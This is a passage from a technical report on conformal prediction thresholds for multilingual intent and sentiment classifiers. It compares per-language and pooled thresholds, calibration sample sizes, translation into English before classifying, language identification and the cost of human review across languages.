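| Khmer | 84% | 94% | 30% | 8% |

A request counts as handled here if its prediction set holds a single label. English's lead over the lowest language in the share of requests handled grew from 30 points to 51 because of how the method adjusts set sizes. Swahili sets had missed the true intent too often, so the method enlarged them, which left fewer with a single label. It shrank the English sets, which had been larger than necessary.

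Part of the increase comes from rounding. gpt-6-luna returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and on one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. A set could then contain a single label only if all the other intents rounded to zero. Rounding also helps explain why Swahili and Javanese overshot the 90% target. Yao and colleagues repeated the test with adaptive prediction sets, which add labels from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a fitted level. With these sets, English's lead grew only from 30 points to 35.

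The two studies are consistent. Vangala and Navya show that per-language thresholds equalise set coverage, but in their Somali results the handled share falls from 90.5% to 57.1%. Yao and colleagues find the same improvement in set coverage and the same kind of loss in automation. Neither group claims that equal set coverage implies equal handled shares.

The agreement also suggests that pooled thresholds don't fail only with simple classifiers. How badly they fail depends on the model, and Vangala and Navya expect a fine-tuned encoder to defer less than their own classifier.

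### How many labelled examples does each language need?

Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. Average set coverage was already 90.4% with only 20, but it varied a lot from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this variation, and its standard deviation is approximately:

standard deviation = √(α × (1 − α) / (n + 2))

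At a 10% error level, this gives about 6 points for 20 examples, 3 for 100 and 2 for 200, which matches Vangala and Navya's measurements. With fewer than nine examples, position k lies beyond the last score, so every set contains all the labels and the application defers everything.

A 3-point standard deviation matters more when there are many languages. With 99 examples, a language has about a 6% chance of set coverage below 85%, so an application with 51 languages would have about three such cases on average. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 examples, which usually keeps set coverage between 88% and 92%.

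The calibration examples also have to come from the same source as the text the classifier will handle. When Vangala and Navya calibrated per-language thresholds on AfriSenti's official development data and tested them on its official test data, the prediction sets contained the correct label only 79.8% of the time in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. With random splits of the same tweets, coverage was 90% in all three. The official development and test data are evidently not exchangeable. A team that calibrates on a public benchmark and then classifies its own customers' messages risks a similar drop in coverage.

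A guarantee on selective error needs more labels. Yao and colleagues tested a procedure that starts at a threshold of 0.99 and moves down. At each step, it checks whether the labelled examples above the threshold show, with 90% confidence, that selective error is at most 5%. It stops at the first failure. If the true error rate were 5%, 45 answers would all be right 9.9% of the time, so the procedure needs at least 45 examples above the threshold, even if the classifier gets them all right. In a language where a tenth of requests reach 0.99, collecting 45 at the first step would take about 450 labels.

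The table shows how often the procedure found an acceptable threshold, over all languages and 200 random splits of the 1,000 MASSIVE requests.

| Labelled examples per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Without this check, a threshold fitted to 5% error on the labelled examples produces more than 5% error on new ones about half the time. Reusing English's threshold reduces the number of labelled examples needed but is also unreliable. In a smaller test of gpt-6-luna, a threshold fitted to 5% error in English produced more than 5% error in 12 of 51 languages on MASSIVE and in all 15 languages on XNLI, including English.

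More labels don't make the share of requests handled equal across languages. With 500 labels per language, Perplexity Decider's certified thresholds handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages.

Languages with very few labels could use a threshold calibrated on a group of related languages. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a hierarchy and calibrate a separate threshold only for groups with at least 30 examples. If a group has no valid threshold, or a question doesn't clear it, the system tries the threshold of the wider group. For languages, the levels might be Xhosa, Bantu languages and all languages. In their main tests, the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower with this method than with a single threshold. A language without its own threshold would also again have a guarantee that holds only on average, across the related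 languages in its group.

### Translating the text first

Yao and colleagues also translated all 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests into English with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, then sent the translations to the same three models.

| Original text → English translation | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired gap at 0.9, points | 11.2 → 0.8 | 11.7 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 1.4 |
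| Handled share in Swahili at 0.9 | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
| Selective error in Swahili at 0.9 | 5.8% → 7.1% | 5.2% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.1% |
| English lead at a 5% error target, points | 17.3 → 13.7 | 18.0 → 6.7 | 18.9 → 10.8 |

Translating requests into English nearly closes the paired gap, which is the difference in handled share on requests that the model gets right in both languages. English still has a higher handled share when each language has its own threshold for 5% selective error. A likely reason is that the translations read like ordinary English, which raises confidence, but some have lost or changed the meaning. Microsoft-Decision-1, for example, labels 88% of the English requests correctly and an average of 85% of the translated ones. For gpt-6-luna, the other languages' gain in handled share from translation at the 5% target was too small to distinguish from chance.

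Results on MASSIVE might overstate the benefit of translating requests into English, because translation could recover the original English wording. The translation matched the original exactly in 18.4% of cases. But the paired gap also fell by 8 to 11 points in the half of the translations least similar to the originals. Requests that native speakers wrote in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu are a better test. Translating them raised Microsoft-Decision-1's handled share from 43% to 81% and its accuracy from 70% to 92%, with smaller gains for the other two models.

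Translating text with a weaker model can reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Does System One Transfer?* used a small version of NLLB, an open translation model, to translate regional languages into Indonesian before classifying them with Jev. Accuracy fell in 6 of 13 tests. In Buginese, where Jev was weakest, NLLB's translations added 11.7 points, but human translations of the same sentences added 37.2. The languages that would gain most from translation may also have the worst translators. A developer should therefore compare results with and without translation on labelled examples in each language.

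### Identifying the language

Per-language thresholds work only if the application knows which language a text is in. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text that native speakers had labelled. GlotLID, which had the widest coverage, averaged an F1 of 68.6% over the 96 languages it supports. Large language models weren't a better option. On a mix of test sets in African languages, GPT-5 reached 66.6%, compared with 90.6% for GlotLID.

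An application that serves a few known languages has an easier task and may be able to use the language setting in a customer's account. If it relies on a language identifier, the developer should group the calibration texts by the identifier's output, including its mistakes. The guarantee then holds for texts that the identifier labels as Somali. It doesn't cover Somali texts that the identifier labels as another language, which get that language's threshold.

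Translation can avoid this step. Yao and colleagues did not tell gpt-5.4-mini the source language. A developer could apply one threshold to all the translations but would still need to check selective error in each language.

### The cost of human review

The deferral rate determines how many hours of review are needed. If a review takes three minutes, 1,000 Somali articles need about 5 hours of review under the pooled threshold and 21 under the Somali one. Vangala and Navya advise developers to budget for review separately for each language, and to treat a high deferral rate as a reason to collect more training data. Yao and colleagues did not measure how long people wait for a review or what it costs.

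A second model can classify the sentences on which the first is least confident. *Does System One Transfer?* sent the 30% of sentences where Jev's emotion labels had the lowest confidence to IndoBERT, an Indonesian encoder fine-tuned on each regional language. Macro-F1 rose to 0.676, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone. However, IndoBERT needed 3,000 labelled training sentences per language, far more than are needed to fit a threshold.

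Seeing the label set might also help a reviewer work faster, but the benefit can be unequal. With per-language thresholds, gpt-6-luna's sets averaged 3 intents in English and up to 21.5 in another language, which hardly narrows the choice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that equalising set coverage between groups made the outcomes of people's decisions less fair, because harder groups got larger sets. In one of its tests, people used the sets to identify occupations in photographs. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sets improved the odds of a right answer up to 26% more for one age group than for another when the groups shared a threshold, and up to 51% more when each had its own.

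*Beyond Procedure* recommends making set sizes more equal instead. That advice suits applications where a person makes every decision. If the system acts automatically on single-label sets, shrinking the Somali sets to match the English ones would make it act on more wrong labels. Neither study used languages as its groups.

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If reviewers always correct wrong labels, acting automatically is cheaper when the chance of an error times its cost is less than the cost of a review. When an error costs ten times as much as a review, the break-even confidence is 0.9 in any language where confidence is calibrated. If reviews in Somali cost twice as much because few reviewers read it, the break-even confidence for Somali falls to 0.8. The cheapest thresholds would therefore allow more errors in Somali than in English, so a developer who considers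 that unfair has to set the error limit first and pay for the reviews it requires.
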